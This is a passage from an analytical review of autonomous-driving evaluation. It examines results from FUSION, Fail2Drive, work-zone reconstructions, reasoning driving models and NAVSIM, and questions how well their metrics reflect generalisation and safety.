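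CPQ had the lowest cost in denser traffic, but it never reached its destination. Lin and colleagues describe it as "procrastinating near the starting zone". FUSION is the only method in the table that combined a cost below 1 with a high success rate in both tests. With the flawed-data test as the familiar case, FUSION's generalisation gap was 0.38 in cost and 8 percentage points in success rate.

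An 18% failure rate is still very high. If the test drives were about as long as the recorded ones, FUSION failed roughly once every two minutes of driving.

### Removing parts of the method

The researchers also tested three reduced versions of FUSION, and the policy that had produced the recordings.

| Version | Cost, flawed-data test | Success | Cost, denser traffic | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
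| Full FUSION | 0.52 | 90% | 0.90 | 82% |
| Shorter history of past steps | 0.77 | 34% | 0.79 | 34% |
| Predicts actions only | 0.67 | 41% | 0.60 | 24% |
| No training on state distances | 3.46 | 58% | 5.60 | 8% |
| Policy that produced the recordings | 16.02 | 81% | 17.58 | 72% |

Training on state distances mattered most in the new conditions. Without it, success fell from 58% to 8% when traffic became denser, whereas the full method lost only 8 percentage points. This is good evidence that such training helps the policy generalise, at least for this one change in traffic.

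Two of the reduced versions had a lower safety cost than full FUSION in denser traffic, but they completed only 24% and 34% of their drives.

Lin and colleagues call the model causal because they take the transformer's attention weights to represent which variables depend on which. They found that these weights were more concentrated in the full model than in the version that predicts only actions. The ablations show that the extra predictions improve driving, but they do not test whether the weights identify real causes.

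### What the safety cost consists of

Each collision and each departure from the road adds 1 to the safety cost. Speeding adds 0.02 per time step for every km/h above 40. A car travelling at 50 km/h therefore adds 0.2 per step, and after five steps, or half a second at ten steps a second, it has added as much as a collision.

Because the drive ends at the first collision or road departure, these events can add at most 2 to its cost, and only if both happen in the same step. Every drive with such an event is also a failure. If S is the success rate, then:

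average cost from collisions and departures ≤ 2(1 − S)

average cost from speeding ≥ average cost − 2(1 − S)

For FUSION in denser traffic, S is 0.82, so collisions and departures explain at most 0.36 of the 0.90. Speeding explains the other 0.54 or more. The same calculation for other policies gives:

| Policy in denser traffic | Average cost | Most that collisions and departures can add | Least that speeding adds |
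|---|---|---|---|
| FUSION | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| BCQ-Lag | 6.22 | 1.22 | 5.00 |
| Safe BC | 9.44 | 1.76 | 7.68 |
| Policy that produced the recordings | 17.58 | 0.56 | 17.02 |
| BNN | 19.16 | 0.82 | 18.34 |

In the flawed-data test, Safe BC had a cost of 12.79 and a success rate of 47%. Collisions and departures account for at most 1.06 of the cost, so at least 92% of it came from speeding. The drives that Safe BC copied as "safe" may well have included a lot of speeding.

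The cost column therefore mostly ranks policies by how much they speed. BNN completed 59% of its drives without a collision or road departure, against 39% for BCQ-Lag, even though its cost was three times as high. BCQ-Lag's cost rose by 5.33 between the tests, and most of that rise also came from speeding, since collisions and departures can explain at most 1.22 of it. The paper does not explain why the car would speed more in denser traffic.

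FUSION hardly sped. Even if its entire cost of 0.90 came from speeding, that would amount to less than half a second per drive at 50 km/h. Its cost was lower largely because it obeyed the speed limit, so the success rate is better evidence that it crashed less.

The bound is useless only for CPQ, because its success rate is zero. But if CPQ really stayed so near the start that it never reached 40 km/h, none of its 0.71 can be from speeding. Each collision or departure from the road would then have added between 1 and 2, so between 36% and 71% of its drives would have ended in one, which is possible because a car that barely moves can still leave the road or be in another vehicle's way.

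These calculations assume that the test software followed the rules in the paper. MetaDrive's documentation page *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* shows that the standard environment also ends a drive when the car crashes or leaves the road. But the default cost function penalises only one event per step and does not penalise speeding, so Lin and colleagues must have changed it. If they kept the limit of one event per step, collisions and departures account for at most 0.18 of FUSION's 0.90, and speeding for at least 0.72.

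### What an average below 1 allows

Lin and colleagues correctly note that a drive with a cost below 1 cannot have included a collision or a road departure, since either event alone would cost at least 1. But an average cost below 1 can include drives that crashed. If 18 drives in 100 each ended in a crash costing 1, and speeding added a total of 72 points across all the drives, the average would be 0.90.

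Markov's inequality gives the most that can be concluded from the average alone. For a cost C that is never negative:

Pr(C ≥ 1) ≤ E[C] / 1 = 0.90

So up to 90% of FUSION's drives could have had a cost of 1 or more, if nine in ten had a cost of exactly 1 and the rest had a cost of 0. The success rate is far more informative, because it shows that at most 18% of drives involved a collision or departure. The true share may be lower, since cars that ran out of time also count as failures.

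The paper reports the average as 0.90 ± 0.14 over five random seeds, so some seeds may have exceeded the limit of 1. It does not report how many drives each seed included, so readers cannot calculate a proper margin of error for the 82%.

The researchers measured the parts separately. For each type of road, they plotted how often the car arrived, finished in time, avoided collisions and stayed in its lane, and how much of the time it kept to the speed limit. But they published these results only as radar charts. A table of the values would have made most of the arithmetic above unnecessary.

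### What stayed the same in the denser test

Both tests used the same simulator, sensors and rules for computing cost. The recordings and the tests each covered six road layouts, apparently the same six. The study is therefore mainly about more traffic of a familiar kind. It introduced no new kinds of road user, and no cameras had to cope with different weather or light.

Even the change in traffic is not fully clear. The description of the set-up mentions only density, but the discussion of results adds that the test had "different types of roadblocks". If the roads or obstacles also changed, the drop in performance cannot be attributed to density alone. The number of vehicles also cannot be worked out from a factor of 1.5 alone.

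Other researchers could check these details using the code repository, *FUSION* by HenryLHH, which contains the training and test environments and seven of the comparison methods, and links to the recordings. They could rerun the tests and count collisions, road departures and speeding separately.

Lin and colleagues name two limitations. They tested only in MetaDrive, not in a more realistic simulator such as CARLA. Training on state distances also needs a good estimate of how one state leads to the next, which generally requires varied recordings with good coverage. The second limitation is more serious for unseen situations, because the component that did most to preserve performance in denser traffic depends on the recordings covering the relevant interactions, which is less likely when the traffic is less familiar.

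### Later density tests in CARLA

Nobody appears to have repeated FUSION's test in CARLA, but two later studies have put other offline-trained policies into denser traffic there. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) introduced a method that uses an image-interpreting model to rate how safe each recorded scene looks. On a four-lane road, raising the number of vehicles from 50 to 150 cut the policy's average reward by 48%, compared with 59% for an earlier method, FOSP. The success rate fell from 20% to 15% for the new method and from 10% to 8% for FOSP. Both policies failed so often in the lightest traffic that their success rates had little room to fall. Conservative Q-learning had reached the destination in 59% of ordinary drives on the same road, but the density test did not include it.

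In *DiDrive*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test. They trained policies on over 7,000 drives from Town03, one of CARLA's maps, and tested them there and in Town05, which was not in the recordings. Each result comes from 100 drives. The table shows success rates for their method, also called DiDrive, and for four others.

| Method | Town03, 20 vehicles | Town03, 60 vehicles | Town05, 20 vehicles | Town05, 60 vehicles |
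|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiDrive | 92% | 85% | 89% | 81% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 86% | 74% | 85% | 70% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 77% | 33% | 72% | 58% |
| TD3-BC | 87% | 72% | 81% | 35% |
| QGPO | 16% | 9% | 72% | 49% |

The study reports no separate safety cost, and its definition of success is looser than FUSION's. A drive succeeds if the car neither collides nor leaves the road within 1,000 steps, however far it travels. This probably explains how QGPO succeeded in 72% of drives in Town05 with 20 vehicles while covering only 55 metres on average, compared with 306 metres for DiDrive. Under FUSION's definition, a car that stayed near its starting point would have scored zero, as CPQ did.

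DiDrive still performed well in Town03, where its drop from 92% to 85% is small enough to be due to chance. The policies had an easier task than a real car would, because the simulator supplied them with data about surrounding vehicles. Guo and colleagues do not say how dense the traffic in the recordings was, so 60 vehicles may not have been new to the policies.

For most methods, tripling the traffic did more harm than changing the town, and both changes together could be much worse than either alone. TD3-BC, which combines reinforcement learning with imitation, lost 15 points with denser traffic in Town03, 6 in the new town with light traffic, and 52 in the new town with denser traffic.

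## How driving models perform in situations absent from their training

Denser traffic gives a policy more vehicles to deal with, but vehicles are already familiar from training. A harder test uses a kind of event that the policy's training recordings do not contain, such as a crocodile crossing the road or a wall across both lanes. Researchers often call these long-tail events, because each kind is rare in real traffic but there are many kinds. An event that is rare on real roads may be common in a policy's training data, since a simulator can produce as many roadworks and accidents as a developer wants. A good score on rare events is therefore evidence of generalisation only if the policy was not trained on them.

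### Changing one thing at a time

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) point out in *Fail2Drive* that most tests in the CARLA simulator reuse the scenarios that the models trained on. Their benchmark, also called Fail2Drive, adds 17 new classes of scenario, which developers may not train on. It is a closed-loop test with 200 routes, averaging 219 metres, in one large CARLA map.

The routes form 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting positions and traffic, and differ only in the change under test. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road on one route, and an animal crosses at the same place on the other.

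If the routes were not paired, a comparison of familiar and new routes would mix the effect of novelty with that of sharper bends or busier junctions. The recorded Waymo cases described earlier had this problem, since the test cases seem to have been easier than the training cases. In Fail2Drive, differences in road or traffic cannot explain why a model does worse on the second route of a pair.

The researchers tested seven learned models and averaged the results over three random seeds. A drive counted as a success if the car arrived in time without any infraction.

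| Model | Main input | Success, familiar routes | Success, new routes | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
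| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True positions of objects | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |

Every model did worse on the new routes. The average loss was 15.0 percentage points, or 22.8% in relative terms.

### Relative and absolute drops

The relative drop is the loss divided by the success rate on familiar routes:

relative drop = (S_familiar − S_new) / S_familiar

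A weak model can appear robust because its score has little room to fall on routes it already fails. TCP's driving score fell by only 0.8%, from 24.7 to 24.5, the smallest drop of any model, yet TCP succeeded in fewer than a third of its drives on the new routes. SimLingo's score fell much further, but it still succeeded in 55.0% of its drives on those routes.

Relative changes are also unstable when the starting figure is small. On routes with unfamiliar obstacles, UniAD's combined score rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100. Counting the points lost avoids this problem but still favours weak models, since a model with a success rate of 20% cannot lose more than 20 points. Anyone choosing between models therefore needs to know the success rate on new routes as well as the drop. TransFuser++ had the highest success rate on new routes, at 61.1%.

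Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose that, of 100 pairs, a model succeeds on only the familiar route in 30 and on only the new route in 6. Its net loss is 24 points, but the outcome differed in 36 pairs. Publishing both counts would show how often the change of route made a difference and how often chance may have. Running each route with three seeds reduces the effect of chance on each result but adds no new roads, so a loss as small as Orion's 6 points could partly reflect which 100 pairs the benchmark contains.

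### New behaviour and new appearance

Gerstenecker and colleagues divide the scenarios into four groups. The table shows the average relative change for the four strongest models, HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. The measure is the harmonic mean of driving score (DS) and success rate (SR), 2·DS·SR / (DS + SR), which is low if either is low.

| What is new | Examples | Correct response | Average change |
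|---|---|---|---|
| A distraction | Roadworks beside the road, a picture of a child on a bus stop | Drive on normally | −4.4% |
| The appearance of something to brake for | An animal, a stop sign covered in stickers, a braking car without brake lights | Slow down or stop | −7.2% |
| An obstacle to steer round | Unfamiliar objects, a car parked at an odd angle, roadworks without the usual sign | Go round it | −33.6% |
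| The behaviour required | A fully blocked road, people walking in the lane | Wait, or follow slowly | −53.6% |

The models performed fairly well in unfamiliar situations that required a familiar response, but much worse when they had to do something new. In one scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5% in this scenario, even though it received the objects' positions from the simulator.

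In another scenario, a wall blocks the road, usually printed with a picture of a road. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its path to the road in the picture and identified a vehicle in it. When people were walking in the lane ahead, SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases.

The size of these drops, including the −53.6% and −7.2%, partly reflects how much harder the researchers made each task, as well as its novelty. For the wall, the blocked road and the people in the lane, the familiar route has no event, so the model only has to follow the road. Replacing a pedestrian with an animal changes the task much less. A blocked road that the models had practised would be a better comparison for the wall.

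Some failures are also less dangerous than a success rate makes them look. When stop signs were altered, the share of SimLingo's drives with a stop-sign infraction rose from 6% to 33%. The model still recognised the signs, but it stopped too far from the line for the simulator to count the stop. Fail2Drive counts a drive as unsuccessful whether the model stops too early or collides, and it has no separate safety cost.

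The driving score creates a different problem when the right response is to wait, because a car that rams the obstacle and finishes its route can outscore one that stops and never restarts. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), a follow-up that reuses several Fail2Drive scenarios, makes a similar objection to how the score can rank an agent that forces its way past.

### Do hand-written rules cope better?

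Gerstenecker and colleagues also tested a rule-based driver, a privileged planner whose rules they had extended specifically to handle the new scenarios. It succeeded in 97.0% of drives on familiar routes and 95.3% on new ones. This result shows that the routes can be driven successfully, which matters because failure on an impossible route would not be evidence of a weakness in a model. It does not show that rules generalise where learning fails, because the researchers would have had to fix the rules before designing the scenarios to test that.

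In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 4,244 drives through work zones in 17 US cities from ordinary dashcam videos. They recovered each car's path by matching the video to Google Street View images, placed the cones, barriers and vehicles in three dimensions, and aligned the result with an independent street map.

To check the reconstructions, the researchers replayed each human driver's path in nuPlan, a simulator built around recorded city driving. The videos showed no incidents caused by the driver, so a low nuPlan score probably meant an error in the reconstruction or the map. They kept the 2,201 scenes that scored above 90 out of 100. This may also have removed some correct reconstructions of unusual scenes, since nuPlan deducts points for hard braking and sharp steering.

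They then ran 15-second closed-loop tests of privileged planners trained on ordinary nuPlan driving but not on the work zones. PDM-Closed follows hand-written rules. Pluto is a learned planner, with a hybrid version that adds a rule-based safety mechanism. The table also includes scores from val14, a standard set of common nuPlan scenes, as listed in *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026). In all these tests, the surrounding vehicles react to the car.

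| Planner | Type | Score, ordinary scenes | Score, work zones | Collisions, work zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 76.1 | 18.0 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.7 | 31.3 | 39.1% |
| Pluto | Learned | not listed | 40.3 | 6.8% |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.1 | 53.7 | 1.8% |
| Pluto | Hybrid | 89.7 | 59.7 | 1.6% |

The rule-based and hybrid planners scored highest in the work zones, and their scores also fell less relative to ordinary scenes. PDM-Closed's score was 42% lower, compared with 76% for PlanTF. The routes were not paired, and the maps and the definition of drivable road also differed, so it is uncertain whether the work zones caused the whole drop. PlanTF's low collision rate is weak evidence of safe driving because the planner barely moved.

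Even the best planners did poorly, mainly because of the layout of the roadworks. Cones often direct traffic out of its usual lane, so Ghosh and colleagues counted only the lanes near the human driver's route as drivable. In tests where other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, dropping this restriction raised the hybrid planner's score from 57.5 to 68.8. Removing all moving traffic instead raised it only to 62.2. PDM-Closed tends to follow the centre of its lane and cannot change lanes, which makes it safe on an ordinary street but leaves it stuck in many work zones.

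Older results from interPlan show a similar ranking. This closed-loop benchmark alters nuPlan scenes to include construction zones, accidents, jaywalking pedestrians, stopped vehicles and difficult lane changes. Wu and colleagues report that PDM-Closed scored 42 on the official set of 80 scenarios, while several planners trained only by imitation scored between 4 and 37.

Rule-based planners also need tuning. SPDM, a variant of PDM-Closed, scored 42.0 on interPlan when it compared 15 candidate paths at each step and 63.7 when it compared 60. Comparing 60 paths reduced its score in ordinary scenes from 92.3 to 91.6. Choosing between the two settings by their interPlan scores would make interPlan part of the training, as with the test maps discussed earlier.

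### Missed objects, memorised cues and missing fallbacks

A model may fail to detect an unfamiliar obstacle and hit it. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that TransFuser++ and HiP-AD tended to react correctly to animals with a somewhat human shape, such as deer and zebras, but often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles.

Perception errors cannot be the whole explanation. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop in success of all seven models, but it receives object positions from the simulator and no camera images, so it cannot have misread the picture on the wall. On one blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead and still planned to drive at full speed.

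Memorised cues explain many of the other failures. When the researchers removed the main warning sign from CARLA's standard roadworks, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0. PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones instead, and its score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed them but left the warning sign in place. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not obstructing traffic, probably because cones usually stand in that position.

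Imitation training does little to favour general rules over narrower ones that fit the recordings equally well. If all the roadworks in the recordings have both cones and a sign, a policy that steers round cones copies the expert just as accurately as one that steers round any solid object, and the two behave differently only when the cones are missing.

The blocked road points to a third cause, the lack of a fallback such as stopping when there is no clear way forward. The training recordings included only obstacles that a car could get past, so they contained no example of waiting for a blocked road to clear. When the road was blocked, the models mostly kept following the lane. This cause is hard to distinguish from memorisation by watching the failures, since both lead to a car that drives on when it should stop. Repairing one part of the system at a time is more informative, and some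 of the work on run-time checks described below does this.

### Language models and stated reasoning

Many recent driving models start from a language model trained on large collections of text and images. Such a model may have learned what a crocodile is even if no recorded drive contains one. Fail2Drive allows this kind of pretraining, but SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, still lost 30.6% of its success rate. When people were walking in front of the car, SimLingo's text output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

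Generated text does not reliably improve driving, even in familiar scenarios. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo with and without it on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 220 routes. The text improved driving on 14.5% of routes and worsened it on 23.6%, with no clear effect on the rest.

More precise text can help more. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used one model to write detailed driving instructions, such as to slow down quickly and move slightly to the right, and a second model to carry them out. In closed-loop tests, the system's driving score was 4.77 points above SimLingo's on Bench2Drive as a whole, and 8.04 points above it on 11 rare scenario types, including accidents and construction zones. But these are standard CARLA scenarios, and the system trained on SimLingo's CARLA recordings, so the result is evidence of better driving in difficult situations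 but much weaker evidence of better driving in new ones. Each decision also took 2.51 seconds to compute, a delay that the simulator can remove by pausing but that would remain in real traffic.

The most detailed evidence for real roads comes from an open-loop test. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) released KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 nine-second scenes recorded in south-west Germany. The scenes include road closures, accidents, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at over 100 km/h. Each model proposes a path for the next five seconds, which the researchers compare with several reference paths. A path like the expert's scores 10 points, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores 7, a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction scores 4, and a crash scores 0. A path that doesn't closely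 match any of the references scores 3.5. The researchers deduct up to 2 points for uncomfortable driving.

| Model | States its reasoning? | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Epona | No | 2.74 |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better, which is true of the best ones but not of AutoVLA. Even Alpamayo 2 had a median score of 3.5, so its typical path did not closely match any acceptable path.

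The models' stated reasoning also contributes little to their scores. When the researchers removed it, the scores of AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models rose slightly, and OneVL's fell slightly. Alpamayo 2 carried out all of its stated actions in only 14% of scenes. Its advantage over the older models may therefore come from its training data, its size or another part of its design.

For eight of ten reasoning models, including general-purpose ones, the stated actions were usually better than the planned path when the two disagreed. Passing the stated actions to a simple model of the car's motion improved these models' scores. The other two, the Alpamayo models, planned better paths than they described.

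A KITScenes score does not measure whether a car would recover from a mistake or how other drivers would react. In a separate comparison using simulated scenes, the score had a correlation of 0.59 with the closed-loop driving score, so it explained only about a third of the variation in closed-loop performance. Some situations in KITScenes, such as night driving, may also be well represented in the models' training data.

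### Practising rare events

If models fail because their training data are narrow, broader data should help. Ghosh and colleagues trained PlanTF on reconstructed work zones from one city, then from progressively more, up to all 17. Data from one city already improved its score on the full test set, and ten cities gave most of the total improvement. With all 17, PlanTF roughly matched the Diffusion Planner that had never trained on work zones. That planner scored 24.0, far below PDM-Closed's 53.0. The amount of data grew with the number of cities, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from variety.

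Wu and colleagues trained TerraZero, a privileged planner, by self-play, in which copies of a policy drive among one another and learn by trial and error. They used no recorded human driving. The training scenes were built from nuPlan's maps of real roads, with construction cones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians placed at random. TerraZero scored 94.2 on ordinary scenes, just above the 93.8 of the best earlier learned planner. Its lead was much larger on interPlan's official set, where it scored 70.9 against 42.1 for the best earlier learned planner in the comparison. On a larger interPlan set, it scored 95.5 for avoiding collisions that would have been its fault, but 67.1 for progress along the route, its weakest result.

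TerraZero's interPlan result is strong evidence that learned planners can handle rare events they were trained on, but weaker evidence that they can handle unforeseen ones because, as Wu and colleagues point out, interPlan tests many of the same kinds of event that were in TerraZero's training. A hybrid planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026) scored 74 on interPlan by combining rules with a planner based on a language model, so the best result no longer clearly favours either learning or rules.

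*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that planners trained through self-play overfit to the traffic behaviour they practised against and do worse when the mix of drivers changes. Most benchmarks can't detect this because they use a single model of how other vehicles behave. nuPlan's reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and TerraZero trained partly among vehicles that use the same model, so its interPlan score may benefit from familiar traffic as well as familiar events.

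### Checking the policy as it drives

Newer models have slightly narrowed the gap between familiar and new routes on Fail2Drive. *AutoAgent0* (2026) lists a camera-based model called BevAD with a success rate of 83.3% on familiar routes and 68.7% on new ones. This drop of 14.6 percentage points is smaller than the 17.4-point drop for TransFuser++, and BevAD also succeeds more often on new routes.

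AutoAgent0 leaves the driving model unchanged and checks each proposed path before the car follows it. A separate detector looks for obstacles, and fixed rules reject paths that are likely to cause a collision or leave the road. If no path passes, a language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking, going round the obstacle or reversing, and the rules check that manoeuvre too.

Better detection and recovery manoeuvres raised the success rates of three driving models on both familiar and new routes. Most of the newly successful drives had previously ended in collisions. Better detection mainly fixed cases where the model had missed a pedestrian or an animal, while recovery manoeuvres helped most where the situation called for new behaviour. This suggests that perception errors caused failures in some scenarios and missing fallbacks caused them in others. In some drives, the car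 avoided its earlier collision but stopped before finishing because the system found no acceptable manoeuvre.

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined driving models with programmed skills, such as passing an obstacle or merging into traffic. The skills raised success rates on Fail2Drive, but coding agents had revised them using records of earlier Fail2Drive drives. The driving models had not trained on the new scenarios, but the agents had adapted the skills to those scenarios, much as Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the rule-based driver.

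Huang and colleagues also did not use one benchmark, Longest6, during development. Its 36 routes are one to two kilometres long and test sustained driving more than new kinds of event. On these routes, the driving score of a model called AutoMoT rose from 25 to 52 out of 100, and SimLingo's rose from 22 to 47. The skills therefore helped beyond the routes used to refine them, although both systems still lost about half the points.

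## What recorded drives and simulators can show about a policy

All the driving results described so far come from recordings or simulators. These tests are cheap and put nobody in danger, but each leaves out part of what happens on a road. The table lists the main settings, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Setting | Does the car follow the policy's plan? | What other road users do | How the test can mislead |
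|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop comparison | No | Repeat the recording | The policy never has to deal with its own errors |
| Simulation with replayed traffic | Yes | Repeat the recording | Other drivers ignore the car, or make room for one that isn't there |
| Simulation with reactive traffic | Yes | Follow a model of driving | Real drivers may behave differently |
| Camera scenes rebuilt from recordings | Yes | Repeat the recording or follow a model | Images may be wrong where the recording car never went |
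| Public road | Yes | Drive as they like | Dangerous situations are rare and never repeat exactly |

### Good forecasts and bad driving

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested the same planners in open loop and closed loop in nuPlan and found that the two scores were negatively correlated. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's eight-second forecast matches the path the human drove. The closed-loop score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort in a 15-second simulated drive. Both scores are out of 100.

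| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with a learned addition | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | Recording | 100 | 94 | 80 |

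PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, although it uses only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles. In closed-loop driving, its small errors build up and it can end up off the road. The Intelligent Driver Model sometimes takes a different lane from the human driver, which greatly lowers its open-loop score but is not bad driving.

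PDM-Hybrid shows that the open-loop score may have little to do with driving. It takes PDM-Closed's path and lets a network adjust only the part more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the adjustments don't change how the car drives, but they raise the open-loop score from 42 to 84.

Learned planners have since caught up with rule-based ones in ordinary nuPlan scenes, but open-loop and closed-loop results still differ. In *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025), one model's open-loop plans always reached the goal at two intersections where it had to find its own gap in traffic. In closed-loop driving, it made only 76% of the required progress when going straight and 45% when turning right.

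### Replayed and reactive traffic

The last row of the table points to a problem with closed-loop tests too. The human driver's recorded path scores 94 when the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. It scores 80 when they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, because they move differently while the recorded path stays the same. The human's driving is identical in both tests, so the 14-point drop comes entirely from the simulation.

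Replayed traffic can cause rear-end crashes, as described earlier, but it can also hide a crash. Suppose a van in the recording slows down to let the human driver merge. In the replay, it slows at the same moment for any policy, including one that would have forced its way in without checking.

Policies sometimes do better with reactive traffic than with replayed traffic, and sometimes worse. In the work zones that Ghosh and colleagues reconstructed, the Diffusion Planner collided in 51.8% of drives with replayed traffic and 39.1% with reactive traffic. In ordinary nuPlan scenes, *MDG* (2025) lists the same planner's scores as 89.9 with replayed traffic and 82.8 with reactive traffic, while PDM-Closed's score hardly changed (92.8 and 92.1). Switching to reactive traffic therefore widened the gap between the two planners from 3 points to 9.

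In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the rule-based vehicles with ones controlled by a neural network. They ran the same planner through eight-second simulations with different traffic models. Its collision rate was 1.53% with replayed traffic, 2.33% with the Intelligent Driver Model, 1.45% with their own model, and 8.92% with another learned model, whose vehicles did not react. The rate varied sixfold without any change to the planner. Peng and colleagues explain that vehicles following the Intelligent Driver Model respond only to the vehicle ahead, so they react late to a car coming from another direction.

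Their own traffic matches recorded driving more closely in its spread of paths and times to collision. This is an improvement, but safety tests depend on how people respond when a car makes a serious mistake, and ordinary recordings contain few examples of those responses. A planner may also have an advantage in familiar traffic, as with TerraZero. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, warns of this for planners based on the Intelligent Driver Model. Peng and colleagues find that learned planners look better in learned traffic, and these planners could have the same advantage if they and the traffic model learned from the same recordings.

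### How well NAVSIM predicts closed-loop results

NAVSIM is a compromise between the two kinds of test. In its first version, the policy plans a four-second path from real sensor data, and the simulated car follows that path while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The PDM score for the run combines safety and progress. The policy cannot react to what happens during the run, so Yang and colleagues regard this as an open-loop test with simulated scoring.

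*NAVSIM* (2024) found that, across 151 planners, the PDM score agreed with nuPlan's closed-loop score much better than nuPlan's open-loop score did. The benchmark also leaves out easy scenes. On unfiltered recordings, holding the same speed and direction scored 79 out of 100, against 91 for the human drivers. On the filtered scenes, it scored 22 and the human drivers scored 95.

The second version tests whether a policy can recover from being slightly out of place. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe a method that works as follows:

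1. Before testing any policy, the researchers build a three-dimensional model of each recorded scene. From it they render camera images at about a dozen positions around the point that the human reached four seconds later, up to two metres to either side.
2. The policy plans from the original images, and the simulator carries out the plan for four seconds and gives it a score s₁.
3. The policy also plans from each rendered position i, and each plan gets a score s₂,ᵢ.
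4. The final score counts the rendered positions nearest to the end of the policy's first plan most heavily.

The formula is:

score = s₁ × (Σ wᵢs₂,ᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ), with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance from position i to the end of the first plan, and σ² is 0.1. If distances are in metres, a position half a metre away has a weight of 0.29 and one a metre away has 0.007, compared with 1 for an exact match. The second stage therefore depends mostly on one or two nearby positions.

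Across 83 planners, the two-stage score correlated at 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. It needed about 13 decisions per scene, compared with 80 for a closed-loop test. But nuPlan's closed-loop simulator does not supply camera images, so all 83 were privileged planners. The correlation has not been tested for camera-based policies, which NAVSIM was built to test. The two scores also use similar formulas, which should raise the correlation. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts performance on real roads.

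A camera-based policy called LTF scored 62.3 on the original images and 61.0 on rendered copies of the same views, so rendering itself had little effect on the score. It scored only 44.2 on views rendered from the displaced positions. DrivoR, a policy from *Driving on Registers* (2026), came close to human level on NAVSIM's first version. On the second version, its subscore for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 99.1 on the original images to 92.3 at the displaced positions.

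Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight methods on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The table shows five of these methods.

| Method | NAVSIM: avoiding at-fault collisions | NAVSIM: PDM score | Bench2Drive: driving score | Bench2Drive: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoTE | 98.5 | 88.3 | 61.7 | 31.4% |
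| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 88.6 | 73.9 | 50.0% |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42.4% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70.0% |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60.0% |

The PDM score put the eight methods in nearly the same order as the driving score, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Distance from the human's path was a poor guide to the driving score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 for seven methods, though the values they publish give −0.14. With so few methods, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

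NAVSIM's collision subscore had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the driving score, compared with 0.83 for progress along the route. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, so the subscore barely separates them. WoTE and SparseDriveV2 have the same collision subscore, but one succeeded in 31% of its closed-loop drives and the other in 70%. NAVSIM may therefore be a reasonable guide to how methods will rank in CARLA but a poor guide to which will crash less.

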